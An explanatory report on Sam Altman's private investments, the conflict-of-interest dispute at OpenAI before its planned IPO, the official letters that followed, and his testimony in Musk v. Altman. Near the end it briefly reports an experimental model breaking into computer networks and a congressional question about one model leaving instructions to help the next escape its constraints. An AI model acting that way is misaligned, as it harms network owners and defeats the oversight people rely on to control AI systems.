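# Sam Altman's private investments and the conflict-of-interest dispute at OpenAI before its planned IPO

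## OpenAI, Altman's outside holdings and the postponed listing

Sam Altman is the chief executive and a co-founder of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI. His fortune is invested in several hundred other companies, most of them startups, and some do business with OpenAI. People have argued over that arrangement since at least November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, who returned within days. The argument intensified in April 2026, when OpenAI was preparing an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Berber Jin and Kate Clark reported in the Wall Street Journal that month that Altman had sought OpenAI's money for businesses he partly owned. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarised their findings a day later.

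### A company under a nonprofit

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for its research. In October 2025 it completed a recapitalisation that changed its ownership structure. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the subsidiary became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated mission and consider the interests of people other than its shareholders. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation still controls the company because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time.

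When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI's shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors and current and former employees held the other 47%. OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), put the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. At the end of 2025, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in equity and another $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). If OpenAI overpaid a supplier, these owners would bear the loss. About a quarter of it would fall on the Foundation, which is a charity, and none would fall directly on Altman.

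The people who oversee the company for the nonprofit Foundation are largely the people who direct it. Altman sits on the Foundation's board with seven independent directors, and Bret Taylor chairs it. All but one of the eight, including Altman, also took voting seats on the company's board, though OpenAI promised that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year.

### How Altman built the portfolio and how he holds it

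Altman founded his first company, the location-sharing startup Loopt, shortly before dropping out of Stanford in 2005. He sold it in 2012 and used the proceeds to start a venture fund, Hydrazine. Hydrazine's largest outside investor was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, according to Fore (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the investing advice billionaire Peter Thiel gave him*. From 2014 to 2019 Altman was president of Y Combinator, an accelerator that gives very young companies a little money and a lot of advice in return for a small stake. Paul Graham, a Y Combinator co-founder and early backer of Loopt, recruited him.

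That job put Altman in front of founders before most investors had heard of them. Jin and Clark wrote that he used it to build a personal portfolio of hundreds of startups, on the scale of a large venture firm. His early bets included Reddit, Airbnb and the payments company Stripe. He also made less conventional investments, and he credits Thiel and Graham with teaching him that the best investments almost never look popular at the time. One example is Helion, a Washington state company that is trying to build nuclear fusion power plants and is among his largest holdings. He first invested in it in 2014 or 2015 and added $375 million in 2021.

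Altman holds some of these investments through Hydrazine, which, The Information reported, invested other people's money alongside his. It kept raising money long after he took over at OpenAI. Its fourth fund dates from March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. Fortune (2023) found that the University of Michigan's endowment, an investor in that fund, had also invested in OpenAI directly and in OpenAI's corporate venture fund. By 2026 Hydrazine had changed from a venture firm into a family office, which manages one family's wealth. Altman also has other investment vehicles and owns some stakes personally. Fortune (2024) carried a Bloomberg estimate that he had $1.2 billion in the Hydrazine funds and another $434 million elsewhere, and described the sources of his wealth as "relatively opaque".

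When someone invests through a fund, the startup's list of shareholders may name only the fund, which makes the person's holding harder to trace. A fund manager also usually takes a share of the profit on outside investors' money, so he can gain from shares that his own money did not buy.

The best-known count of Altman's portfolio is out of date. Jin, Dotan and Hagey (2024), in *The Opaque Investment Empire Making OpenAI's Sam Altman Rich*, used company filings and their own reporting for the Wall Street Journal to put his holdings at at least $2.8 billion in early 2024. The holdings covered more than 400 companies by Altman's own estimate, and the reporters found that a growing number of these were customers or partners of OpenAI. OpenAI was then valued at $86 billion, about a tenth of its valuation two years later.

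The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) gave Forbes's estimate of Altman's net worth as $4 billion in May 2026. The Forbes estimate was a little over $3.3 billion when Fore cited it in August. Neither figure is directly comparable with the Journal's $2.8 billion, which was a minimum for the holdings Altman controlled, because net worth subtracts his debts.

### Borrowing against shares

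Most of the companies in the portfolio are private, so their shares do not trade on an exchange and usually get a new price only when the company raises money. The amount investors pay for part of the company implies a price for the whole, called its valuation. In June, for example, Helion (2026) announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, up from $5.4 billion in January 2025. The new investors were buying about 3% of the company, and the price they paid set the price of everyone else's shares.

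Altman confirmed in court in May 2026 that he owned roughly a third of Helion. GeekWire reported that the stake was worth about $1.65 billion as of late 2025. If he still had close to a third after the June round, his stake was now worth about $5 billion on paper, more than Forbes's August estimate of everything he owned. Forbes may have marked down shares that are hard to sell, subtracted loans, or not yet included the June price. Outside estimates of Altman's total wealth are too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

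Altman's paper gains matter more because he can borrow against them without waiting for a sale. Jin, Dotan and Hagey reported that he draws on a line of credit from JPMorgan Chase, his longtime personal bank, and that it had let him invest hundreds of millions of dollars more in private companies. They called such borrowing rare among venture capitalists, and risky because so many young companies fail. Altman has pledged startup shares as collateral, which the bank can claim if he does not repay.

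Suppose a bank lends up to 30 cents for each dollar of pledged shares, so that shares worth $100 million support a $30 million loan. If the next funding round doubles the share price, the limit rises to $60 million, and the owner can borrow another $30 million to buy into more startups without selling any shares. If the price halves, the limit drops to $15 million, and the bank may ask the owner to repay half the loan or pledge more collateral. The borrower therefore has a stake in the price set at the next round, perhaps years before any sale. OpenAI can affect that price because a large contract with OpenAI makes a startup more attractive to investors, and OpenAI can also invest in the round itself.

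### Conflict of interest, self-dealing and recusal

The dispute involves three terms that people on both sides sometimes confuse. One is *conflict of interest*, which means that someone who decides for an organisation could gain personally from the decision. For example, a hospital manager who owns part of a laundry business has a conflict of interest when choosing a contractor to wash the hospital's sheets. The conflict exists before the manager does anything, and it remains even if the manager picks a rival laundry, or picks the business they partly own because it is the cheapest and best.

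*Self-dealing* means using a position of trust to make an organisation act for one's own profit. For example, a manager might steer a contract at an inflated price to a laundry they profit from. An accusation of self-dealing needs evidence of what the person did.

The usual remedy is *recusal*, in which the manager leaves the decision to colleagues who don't own a laundry. But a manager who skips the final vote may still have written the requirements or suggested using the laundry. The colleagues may also report to the manager and know which bid the manager would prefer.

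Altman has a conflict of interest whenever OpenAI considers a deal with Helion, as anyone with his large stake in Helion would. The conflict does not show that he did anything wrong. He testified that he consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, so the remaining disagreement is over how much those recusals covered and whether anything he did outside them amounts to self-dealing.

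### The listing that slipped

As of April 2026, OpenAI planned to list that year at a valuation of around $850 billion. A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form S-1. It may first submit a confidential draft, so that SEC staff can comment before investors read it. Grinstein (2026), in *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*, reported on 8 June that OpenAI had submitted such a draft.

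The expected listing date began to move almost at once. PYMNTS reported in *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026) that Altman had told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year", which left room for 2027. Later in June the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, possibly at a valuation of $1 trillion. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

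When Fortune asked Altman in September about going public, he said "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). A researcher had just resigned from OpenAI's rival Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and Altman said it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety." He added that OpenAI had to be free to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

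Safety fears may well have been a real reason for the delay, but they are unlikely to have been the only one. OpenAI was leaning towards a delay by June, and Ma recalls that the market was a top consideration then. SpaceX had just listed, and its shares had jumped and then quickly tumbled. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present concerns.

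OpenAI has kept raising private money in the meantime, on worse terms than it wanted. In September it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By late October the valuation was down to $1.25 trillion, and people familiar with the round were calling it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*. In early November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at a conference that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. A few days later, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that the company had raised $11 billion, the first large sum in the round.

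OpenAI's funding round, capped at $20 billion, was still open at the start of December, and the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The delay matters to the dispute over Altman's holdings because, while the filing stays confidential, the public cannot read whatever OpenAI has told the SEC about its dealings with companies he partly owns.

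### Three positions

Altman's critics argue that his outside investments give him reasons to steer OpenAI's money and contracts towards companies he partly owns, and that OpenAI has disclosed too little for outsiders to check whether he does.

OpenAI and Altman respond that he has been open about his investments and recuses himself from decisions involving them, and that an audit committee of independent directors reviews potential conflicts, as Taylor told the Journal in a 2024 statement that Quartz reprinted.

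A third group blames the way OpenAI pays Altman, arguing that a chief executive with a $66,000 salary and no direct equity will always have more to gain outside the company than in it.

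## The critics' case that Altman's stakes influence OpenAI's decisions

Most criticism of Altman's investments since the spring of 2026 draws on one Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's Side Hustles Blur the Line Between OpenAI's Interests and His Own*, by Berber Jin and Kate Clark. The Journal published it on 16 April, and the Indian business paper Mint republished it. Within four weeks, the chairman of a congressional committee and ten state attorneys general had cited the Journal's reporting in official letters.

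### The April 2026 report

The directors who fired Altman in 2023 had worried about how little they knew of his investments. Jin and Clark wrote that a new board pledged to fix the problem, but that "it never went away."

In March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale finished reviewing Altman's firing, OpenAI said it planned to "strengthen" its conflict-of-interest policy but did not elaborate, according to a news story from that week, *Openai sam altman investigation board results*. The board also created the audit committee. By April 2026, it had still not published the details of the new policy, so nobody outside the company could compare what the board had promised with what it did.

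The phrase "never went away" could mean that Altman still owned the shares and so still had a conflict of interest, which no committee could have ended without making him sell. It could also mean that the new safeguards had failed to keep his interests out of OpenAI's decisions, which is a much more serious charge. Jin and Clark offered two main episodes that bear on the second: Altman's proposal that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into Helion, and his approach to the rocket maker Stoke Space about a tie-up with OpenAI.

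Readers can check parts of the report against public statements. Helion announced its January 2025 funding round. The old board said Altman had not been "consistently candid". Bret Taylor, the chairman, defended Altman, and Altman said on a podcast that he was "zero percent" excited about being a public-company chief executive. These facts provide background but don't show Altman pushing OpenAI towards a company he partly owns.

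Jin and Clark relied heavily on unnamed sources for that. "People familiar with the matter" told them that Altman held shares in Stoke through Hydrazine. One unnamed person said Altman had asked SoftBank, which was then negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, to invest in Helion too. The employees unnerved by the Helion proposal are also anonymous.

Anonymous sources are common in reporting on confidential deals because people who discuss them with reporters can lose their jobs. Their anonymity doesn't suggest that the account was invented, but readers cannot judge what the sources saw or what they wanted. Altman's testimony in May has since supported part of the account. He said he recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, which confirms that there were dealings but doesn't show how hard he pushed for them beforehand.

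### The argument in four steps

Jin and Clark did not set out a formal argument. The critics who build on their report reason roughly like this:

1. Outsiders cannot see what Altman owns.
2. Altman can steer OpenAI towards companies he partly owns.
3. A deal with OpenAI, or even talks about one, makes those companies worth more.
4. So when OpenAI deals with one of them, nobody outside can tell whether the decision served OpenAI or Altman.

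Hardly anyone disputes that Altman's holdings are hard to see. Jin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that much of the portfolio was not widely known, and the April report contrasted Altman with Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose wealth is mostly in shares of the companies they run and often appears in public filings. The public learned the value of Altman's stakes in nine of OpenAI's business partners only because lawyers showed a list of them at the Musk trial in May. The directors may know far more, since Taylor testified that Altman had been "proactive and transparent" with them.

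As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman can suggest a supplier, introduce its founder to colleagues, or decide that OpenAI needs fusion power or rockets. He does not always get what he wants, and OpenAI ultimately declined to invest in Helion. But critics can still argue that he has more influence over the company's choices than anyone else.

A deal that looks small in a company's accounts can matter a great deal to an insider with a large stake in the startup involved. Suppose a startup has 100 million shares, last priced at $10, and the chief executive of a larger company owns 20 million of them, worth $200 million. The larger company then buys 2 million new shares at $30 each, for $60 million, which raises the value of the chief executive's stake to $600 million on paper. If the fair price was still $10, the company has overpaid by $40 million, and the chief executive has a paper gain of $400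 million, ten times as much.

A supply contract can raise a startup's valuation less directly, by promising revenue and reassuring other investors. Business Today reported that Helion has cited its power agreement with OpenAI in conversations with prospective investors. There is less evidence that talks alone can raise a valuation, though a startup could use OpenAI's interest to hurry other investors. When OpenAI stayed out of Helion's funding round, Helion cut both the amount and the valuation it was seeking, which suggests that investors will pay more when OpenAI commits to investing than when it only shows interest. Even the reduced valuation was nearly three times Helion's valuation in early 2025, so the power agreement may have helped.

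The conclusion is about what outsiders can verify. Even if a supplier that Altman partly owns won an OpenAI contract by making the best offer, an investor couldn't tell that contract from a bad one without knowing how much of the supplier Altman owns, what its rivals offered or who first suggested the supplier.

Critics can make this case without evidence of Altman's intent, because investors would be in the same position even if he sincerely believed in fusion and never thought about his own shares. Critics need evidence of intent only when they accuse him of self-dealing.

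Altman's critics have conflated conflicts of interest with self-dealing since at least 2023. Four days after the board fired him, Every's *The Case Against Sam Altman* (2023) compared him with Adam Neumann, who lost his job running the office-rental company WeWork. Neumann had leased his own buildings to WeWork and sold it the trademark for the word "We" for $5.9 million. Altman had been trying to raise billions for a chip company that could sell to OpenAI. Both men had a conflict of interest, but Neumann had completed his deals, at questionable prices, while Altman's chip company was still a plan.

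The argument is therefore a good case for more disclosure by OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI has made bad deals. Its strength also depends on how much the independent directors know. If they know every relevant stake, see the competing offers and get their own advice on price, they can establish that a deal serves OpenAI, and after an IPO the company could show shareholders some of that work. If the directors know almost as little as everyone else, the critics' argument applies to the board too, and Altman's recusals would protect OpenAI only from the conflicts he chose to mention.

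### The House Oversight letter and charitable money

In a letter to Altman on 8 May, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, announced an investigation into nonprofits whose money goes into startups and other for-profit companies (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He wanted to know whether such investments serve to "artificially inflate valuations", and whether charitable donations end up raising the value of companies in which an executive or board member has a stake. He wrote that the findings could lead to legislation on conflicts of interest and on how nonprofits and startups audit themselves.

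Comer asked OpenAI for the following by 22 May:

- a briefing from its chief legal officer, its general counsel or another officer who oversees the audit committee, on how OpenAI identifies and prevents conflicts of interest;
- all documents and communications since 2015 relating to the audit committee;
- all documents and communications since 2015 relating to its past and present conflict-of-interest policies for directors and officers.

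He did not ask for a list of Altman's investments or the records of any particular deal. OpenAI could have complied in full and still told the committee more about its conflict-of-interest rules than about any actual conflicts, unless the audit committee's papers described them.

In the letter, Comer asked for a briefing from a company officer by 22 May. He did not issue a subpoena, so OpenAI faced no legal penalty for missing the date. Some coverage overstated the request. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that the committee had demanded that Altman testify by that date.

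Comer's letter contains little evidence of its own. Five of its nine footnotes cite Jin and Clark, and Comer made a stronger claim than they did. He wrote that the old board had asked Altman to step down "due to" how little it knew about his investments, but Jin and Clark had said only that potential conflicts contributed to the firing.

The Musk trial revealed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backed and owns a percentage of Altman's family fund. Comer took this detail for his letter from a Reuters report. If Altman leaves a decision about one of those startups to Brockman, Brockman has a conflict of interest too. Wieder reported in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that OpenAI had never disclosed the audit committee's findings, so the public does not know whether the committee considered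 Brockman's stakes.

Comer's worry about charity fits OpenAI only loosely. OpenAI's early donors, including Musk, who gave $38 million, funded the nonprofit. The money for Helion would have come from the for-profit company, which gets its money from investors and customers, and OpenAI ultimately did not invest. Still, if OpenAI had invested $500 million and lost all of it, the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns 26% of the company, would have borne about $130 million of the loss. That exposure is a reason to ask what the Foundation's directors knew, but it isn't evidence that anyone diverted a donation.

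### The attorneys general and pension money

On 12 May, four days after Comer's letter, ten state attorneys general, led by Austin Knudsen of Montana, wrote to SEC chairman Paul Atkins. The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists the other nine states as Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and West Virginia. Montana Public Radio's *Briefs* (2026) notes that all ten attorneys general are Republicans. Some reports mention only six states because they follow the Journal's first account, *Sam Altman's Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI's IPO* (Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, 2026), which named six.

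They were concerned about people who would own OpenAI shares after a listing. Many state pension funds invest through index funds, which hold the companies in a stock index. If an index added OpenAI, the funds tracking it would have to buy the shares whatever their managers thought of Altman. The attorneys general called state pension funds likely "forced buyers" of OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026). Unlike individual investors, members of those pension funds could not choose to avoid the shares if they distrusted Altman.

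The attorneys general asked the SEC to make sure that OpenAI's filings disclose four things, which Columbia Gorge News set out in the fullest published summary of the letter:

1. every investment that Altman holds, directly or indirectly, in companies that do business with OpenAI or may do so in future;
2. every transaction in which Altman sought OpenAI's money or custom for a company in which he has a stake, and how the board reviewed, approved or rejected it;
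3. the circumstances of his removal in November 2023, including what the board found about his candour and his failure to disclose outside investments, and what OpenAI has done about it since;
4. the arrangements for managing and disclosing his conflicts after the listing.

This list is much better targeted than Comer's. The second item covers proposals that OpenAI turned down as well as deals it signed, so it would include the Helion investment. It would also give investors the information they need to tell a conflict the board handled well from one it missed. The third item assumes the old board had established that Altman failed to disclose investments.

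The attorneys general were also much blunter than Comer, who wrote of "potential" conflicts. They wrote that Altman "has a history of self-dealing" and that the SEC must not let "that apparent misconduct" continue after a listing. Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin, who saw a copy of the letter, reported that it relied on the Journal's work, as Comer's did. Jin and Clark had described proposals by Altman that would have benefited companies he partly owned. To support the accusation of self-dealing, the attorneys general needed to show that he made those proposals for his own profit, and nothing in the published accounts of their letter shows that he did.

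The attorneys general also warned of "enormous financial risk" to pensions and individual investors. The direct risk looks small. If OpenAI were worth $850 billion and lost an entire $500 million investment, its shareholders would lose about 0.06% of their money, and a pension fund with $100 million in OpenAI would lose about $60,000. Pension funds would have more to fear from a long supply contract at a bad price, or from a scandal that cost OpenAI its chief executive as suddenly as in 2023. The attorneys general's stronger point was that Altman's personal interests have "only limited alignment" with OpenAI's performance, since he owns no direct equity in the company.

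### What came of the letters

Neither letter appears to have produced a public result by early December 2026. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Bloomberg Law and the Los Angeles Times asked for comment in May. Comer's deadline passed, and neither he nor OpenAI seems to have announced a briefing, a written reply or a handover of documents. The SEC also does not seem to have answered the attorneys general publicly.

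Public silence is weak evidence here, because companies often brief congressional committees in private and SEC staff comment on draft filings confidentially. OpenAI submitted its draft registration on 8 June, 27 days after the attorneys general wrote, so the staff have had months to raise the four points. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expected the filing to bring closer scrutiny of OpenAI's related-party transactions and Altman's portfolio. Later that month, Wallstreetcn's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026) reported that the SEC was already investigating. No SEC announcement supports that claim, which may come from confusing the attorneys general's request with an investigation.

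The attorneys general had also turned to the SEC at a time when it was asking less of companies. Under Atkins it has brought fewer enforcement cases on Wall Street, according to Wegmann, Ramkumar and Jin. It has also proposed requiring less disclosure from companies that list at higher valuations, as Catherine Bracy wrote in Fortune in July 2026. Bracy was writing for EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations that had also sent the SEC a letter. The coalition wanted the SEC to pause the listing, or attach conditions to it, until OpenAI had fully disclosed its governance risks.

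Officials have meanwhile become more interested in OpenAI's products. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, led a coalition of 42 attorneys general that served OpenAI with a subpoena. It covered advertising, personal data, the treatment of minors and chatbots' tendency to flatter users, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe*. The subpoena is legally binding, unlike Comer's request, but its reported subjects did not include Altman's investments. On 3 August the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to Altman about an experimental model that had broken into several computer networks. Eight of the ten states behind the May letter also signed the August one.

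Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and a Democrat will then replace Comer as chair. The new chair could repeat the requests, back them with a subpoena or drop them. Robert Garcia, the committee's senior Democrat, received a copy of the May letter.

House Democrats have pressed OpenAI hard this year, mostly about safety, and Altman's investments have not been their priority. In August a group of them sent the company 23 questions, including whether one model had left instructions to help the next escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, which only the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, could then arrange. In October twenty of them asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists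 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). From January they will no longer need Johnson's help to call witnesses, and if Altman testifies, one of them may ask about his investment in Helion.

### Rivals and partisans among the accusers

Some of Altman's accusers have other reasons to want OpenAI in trouble. Musk, whose lawsuit accused Altman of self-dealing, owns a competing AI business. Comer supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency and sent his letter while Musk's case against OpenAI was at trial. Musk's critics say he and other rivals of OpenAI are trying to turn regulators and the public against it.

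The Republicans have also been selective about which conflicts of interest they investigate, which suggests they are less worried about such conflicts than they say. Raw Story's *GOP zeroes in on Sam Altman for self-dealing* (2026) pointed out that they had declined to look into a $500 million investment by Emirati officials in the Trump family's cryptocurrency venture, and had not investigated Qatar's gift of a $400 million aircraft for President Trump's library.

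Partisanship does not fully explain the criticism. Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund and has generally supported Republican efforts to write industry-friendly AI rules, so he is an odd target for a purely partisan attack. Musk's SpaceX faced similar treatment about a week before the attorneys general wrote, when SOC Investment Group asked the SEC to examine the company's filings carefully before its listing. Plenty of the criticism has also come from other sources. Some of the directors who fired Altman were already worried about his investments in 2023, and Every made the comparison with Neumann more than two years before Comer and the attorneys general wrote their letters. The Economic Security Project, an advocacy group, has cited the Musk trial record in raising self-dealing and weak board independence with California's attorney general, a Democrat.

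The four-step argument does not depend on who makes it. Musk's and Knudsen's motives do not change the size of Altman's stake in Helion or the fact that a funding round raises its value. The accusers' motives matter more for claims that rest on their own judgement, such as that Altman has a "history" of self-dealing. They also help predict who will keep raising the issue once the politics change.

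The motives of the unnamed sources may matter most. Jin and Clark reported that some shareholders had privately floated Taylor as a replacement for Altman. If any of the sources on Helion or Stoke shared that wish, they had a reason to describe Altman's proposals in the worst light. Their account could still be true, but the possibility of such a motive is a good reason to want documents showing what Altman proposed, what the audit committee knew at the time, and why OpenAI said no.

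## The defence by OpenAI and Altman

OpenAI and Altman accept that he owns parts of companies that do business with OpenAI. Their defence rests partly on disclosure and recusal. They can also argue that OpenAI had its own good reasons to want the deals, and that it has turned down at least one that Altman wanted.

### Disclosure and approval by others

Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told the Journal in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies" and been open about his investments. He stood by Altman again in the April 2026 report and at the Musk trial in May. Taylor is well placed to speak about Altman's disclosures because he leads the directors who are supposed to receive them. But he joined the board only after it fired Altman, so he cannot say from experience what Altman told the earlier directors.

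Critics reply that outsiders can't tell how much the unpublished policy required of Altman. A strict policy might require him to report the size of every stake and every new purchase, while a loose one might require only a yearly list of company names. The policy and Altman's dated disclosures would show which kind Taylor was praising.

Steven Molo, Elon Musk's lead trial lawyer, cross-examined Altman on 12 May. Molo said Altman had an "obvious conflict" in leading the talks over a 2024 content deal with Reddit, in which Altman then held a large stake. Altman answered that the board was to approve any final terms and that other people had been in the room with him. "This was a well-discussed standard corporate recusal," he said, as The Star reported. He also addressed Helion's 2024 agreement with OpenAI, saying he was "recused from it on both sides" and did not sign it.

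When Molo asked what recusal had meant in practice in the Helion dealings, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Helion's spokesperson supported him, saying that "he recused himself from a potential deal between Helion and OpenAI", but prefaced this with "As Sam has shared". Helion would know what Altman did on its own side, but its statement is weaker evidence of what he did inside OpenAI.

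Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's for-profit company, gives this part of the defence some support. Under that law, a conflict of interest does not by itself make a deal improper. Directors with no stake in the deal can approve it if they know the important facts about the deal and the insider's interest, and act in good faith. Companies also often need an insider's knowledge. Altman testified that the board had asked him to join the Reddit talks because he knew the most about the matter.

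Critics can answer that Altman was involved in these deals well before any final vote. He testified that he had asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion in late 2022 and had vouched for the deal. In the Reddit case he took part in the negotiations, so what he described is closer to independent approval than to recusal. Independent approval can still protect a company, but only if the directors scrutinize the deals the chief executive brings them. Board minutes and emails would show who first proposed each deal, whether the directors saw rival offers, and whether anyone without a stake advised them on the price.

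### The deal OpenAI turned down

OpenAI refused to make the Helion investment that Altman proposed, which is the best public evidence that he cannot simply direct OpenAI's money to his other companies.

The present directors have shown other signs that they are willing to resist Altman. An opinion column in ThePrint, *OpenAI has just the right person to curb its wild spending* (2026), described the board as pressing him on OpenAI's spending and slowing growth. Directors who challenge a chief executive about his budget are more likely to challenge him about a supplier, though the column did not report that OpenAI's directors had challenged Altman about one.

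Critics reply that one refusal does not show how the board handled the deals that went ahead. If the audit committee studied the Helion proposal and rejected it because of Altman's stake or the price, the safeguards worked. The refusal is much weaker evidence about the committee if OpenAI needed the cash elsewhere, or if employees objected before the proposal reached the directors. OpenAI could settle this by disclosing who rejected the investment, when, and why.

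### OpenAI's own reasons for the deals

Some of Altman's stakes are much older than OpenAI's dealings with the companies concerned. He testified that he first invested in Helion in 2015, the year OpenAI began as a small nonprofit. OpenAI and Helion signed their first agreement nine years later. He is very unlikely to have bought those first shares expecting OpenAI to become a customer.

This defence is a good answer to the accusation that Altman buys into startups and then sends them OpenAI's business, but it doesn't resolve the conflict of interest, because he gains as much from a new contract whenever he bought his shares. He also kept investing while running OpenAI, putting more money into Helion in 2021. Comparing the dates of his purchases with the dates when OpenAI first considered each company would show whether he ever bought shares in anticipation of a deal.

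Altman's defenders can also argue that OpenAI would need power, chips and data no matter who owned the companies selling them. Altman testified that he spends "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing resources. He had also invested in technology companies for years, so some overlap between his portfolio and OpenAI's suppliers was likely.

The chip maker Cerebras is the best example for the defence. Molo questioned Altman about its $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI, but Altman's stake in Cerebras was worth only $3.2 million. If the deal had doubled the value of that stake, he would have gained less than 0.1% of his fortune, which Forbes estimated at $4 billion. It is hard to believe that he would commit OpenAI to a $10 billion contract for that gain.

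Helion is much harder to defend. Altman owns roughly a third of it, and it had no revenue when he testified. OpenAI needs electricity, but that does not establish that it needs Helion's, since no company has yet shown that fusion can produce commercially viable power. The defence can point out that Microsoft has agreed to buy power from Helion's first commercial plant, starting in 2028, so OpenAI is not the only company to see promise in it. Microsoft is not a complete outsider, though, because it is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders.

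OpenAI had also not bought or received any power from Helion by the time of the trial. Altman described the 2024 agreement as "a way for us to have the opportunity to do that in the future". This limits how much the agreement can have cost OpenAI so far, though Helion has already cited it to investors. The best evidence of whether OpenAI needed the agreement would be its own comparison of energy suppliers, if it made one. A record showing that OpenAI approached other fusion companies and chose Helion for its price or likely delivery date would strongly support Altman's defence.

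### Leaving the boards of Oklo and Helion

Altman has also given up two outside posts to separate his roles. In 2025 he stepped down as chairman of Oklo, which is developing small nuclear fission reactors. In March 2026 he left the board of Helion, which he had joined as chairman in 2015. Helion's spokesperson said he left "to allow the companies to explore future partnerships".

These departures solve a real problem, because directors must act in their company's interest, and someone who serves both buyer and seller has conflicting duties. As a director of Helion, Altman was supposed to seek a high price for its power, but as OpenAI's chief executive he was supposed to seek a low one. Directors also see confidential plans and vote on major contracts. Once he left, Altman no longer owed Helion a director's loyalty or had a vote on its board.

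Altman still had his Helion shares after he left the company's board. If a contract with OpenAI adds $1 billion to Helion's value, an owner of a third of the company gains about $330 million on paper, whether or not he sits on the board. Critics can fairly say that leaving the board dealt with the smaller of his two conflicts at Helion and left the larger one, his shareholding, in place. The usual remedies for that are to sell the shares or put them in a blind trust, where an independent manager can trade them without telling the owner. A blind trust would do little here, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and Altman would know the trust probably still held them.

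The timing of Altman's departures from the Oklo and Helion boards also weakens the defence. Oklo was not among the nine OpenAI business partners listed in the court exhibit, so Altman seems to have left its board before any deal. He was still Helion's chairman at the time of its 2024 agreement with OpenAI, and left only as the two companies explored a larger one. He testified that he knew of a second agreement in March 2026, the month he left, but not its details.

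Helion's shareholder agreements would show how fully Altman separated from the company. Large investors in startups often have the right to appoint a director, receive financial reports or block a sale. If Altman kept such rights, he could still influence Helion without a seat on its board.

### What Musk accused Altman of

Altman gave most of this testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, the only case so far in which a lawyer has questioned him about his outside investments in front of a jury. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued in federal court in California in August 2024.

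His complaint of November 2024 contained 26 claims. In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to dismiss his accusation that OpenAI had broken a promise to operate as a charitable trust, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Just before the trial Musk dropped his fraud claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. That left two main claims against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman:

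- *breach of charitable trust*, which meant that they had taken donations for a charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose;
- *unjust enrichment*, which meant that they had made gains that it would be unfair to let them keep.

Musk also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust, a claim that could succeed only if the first one did.

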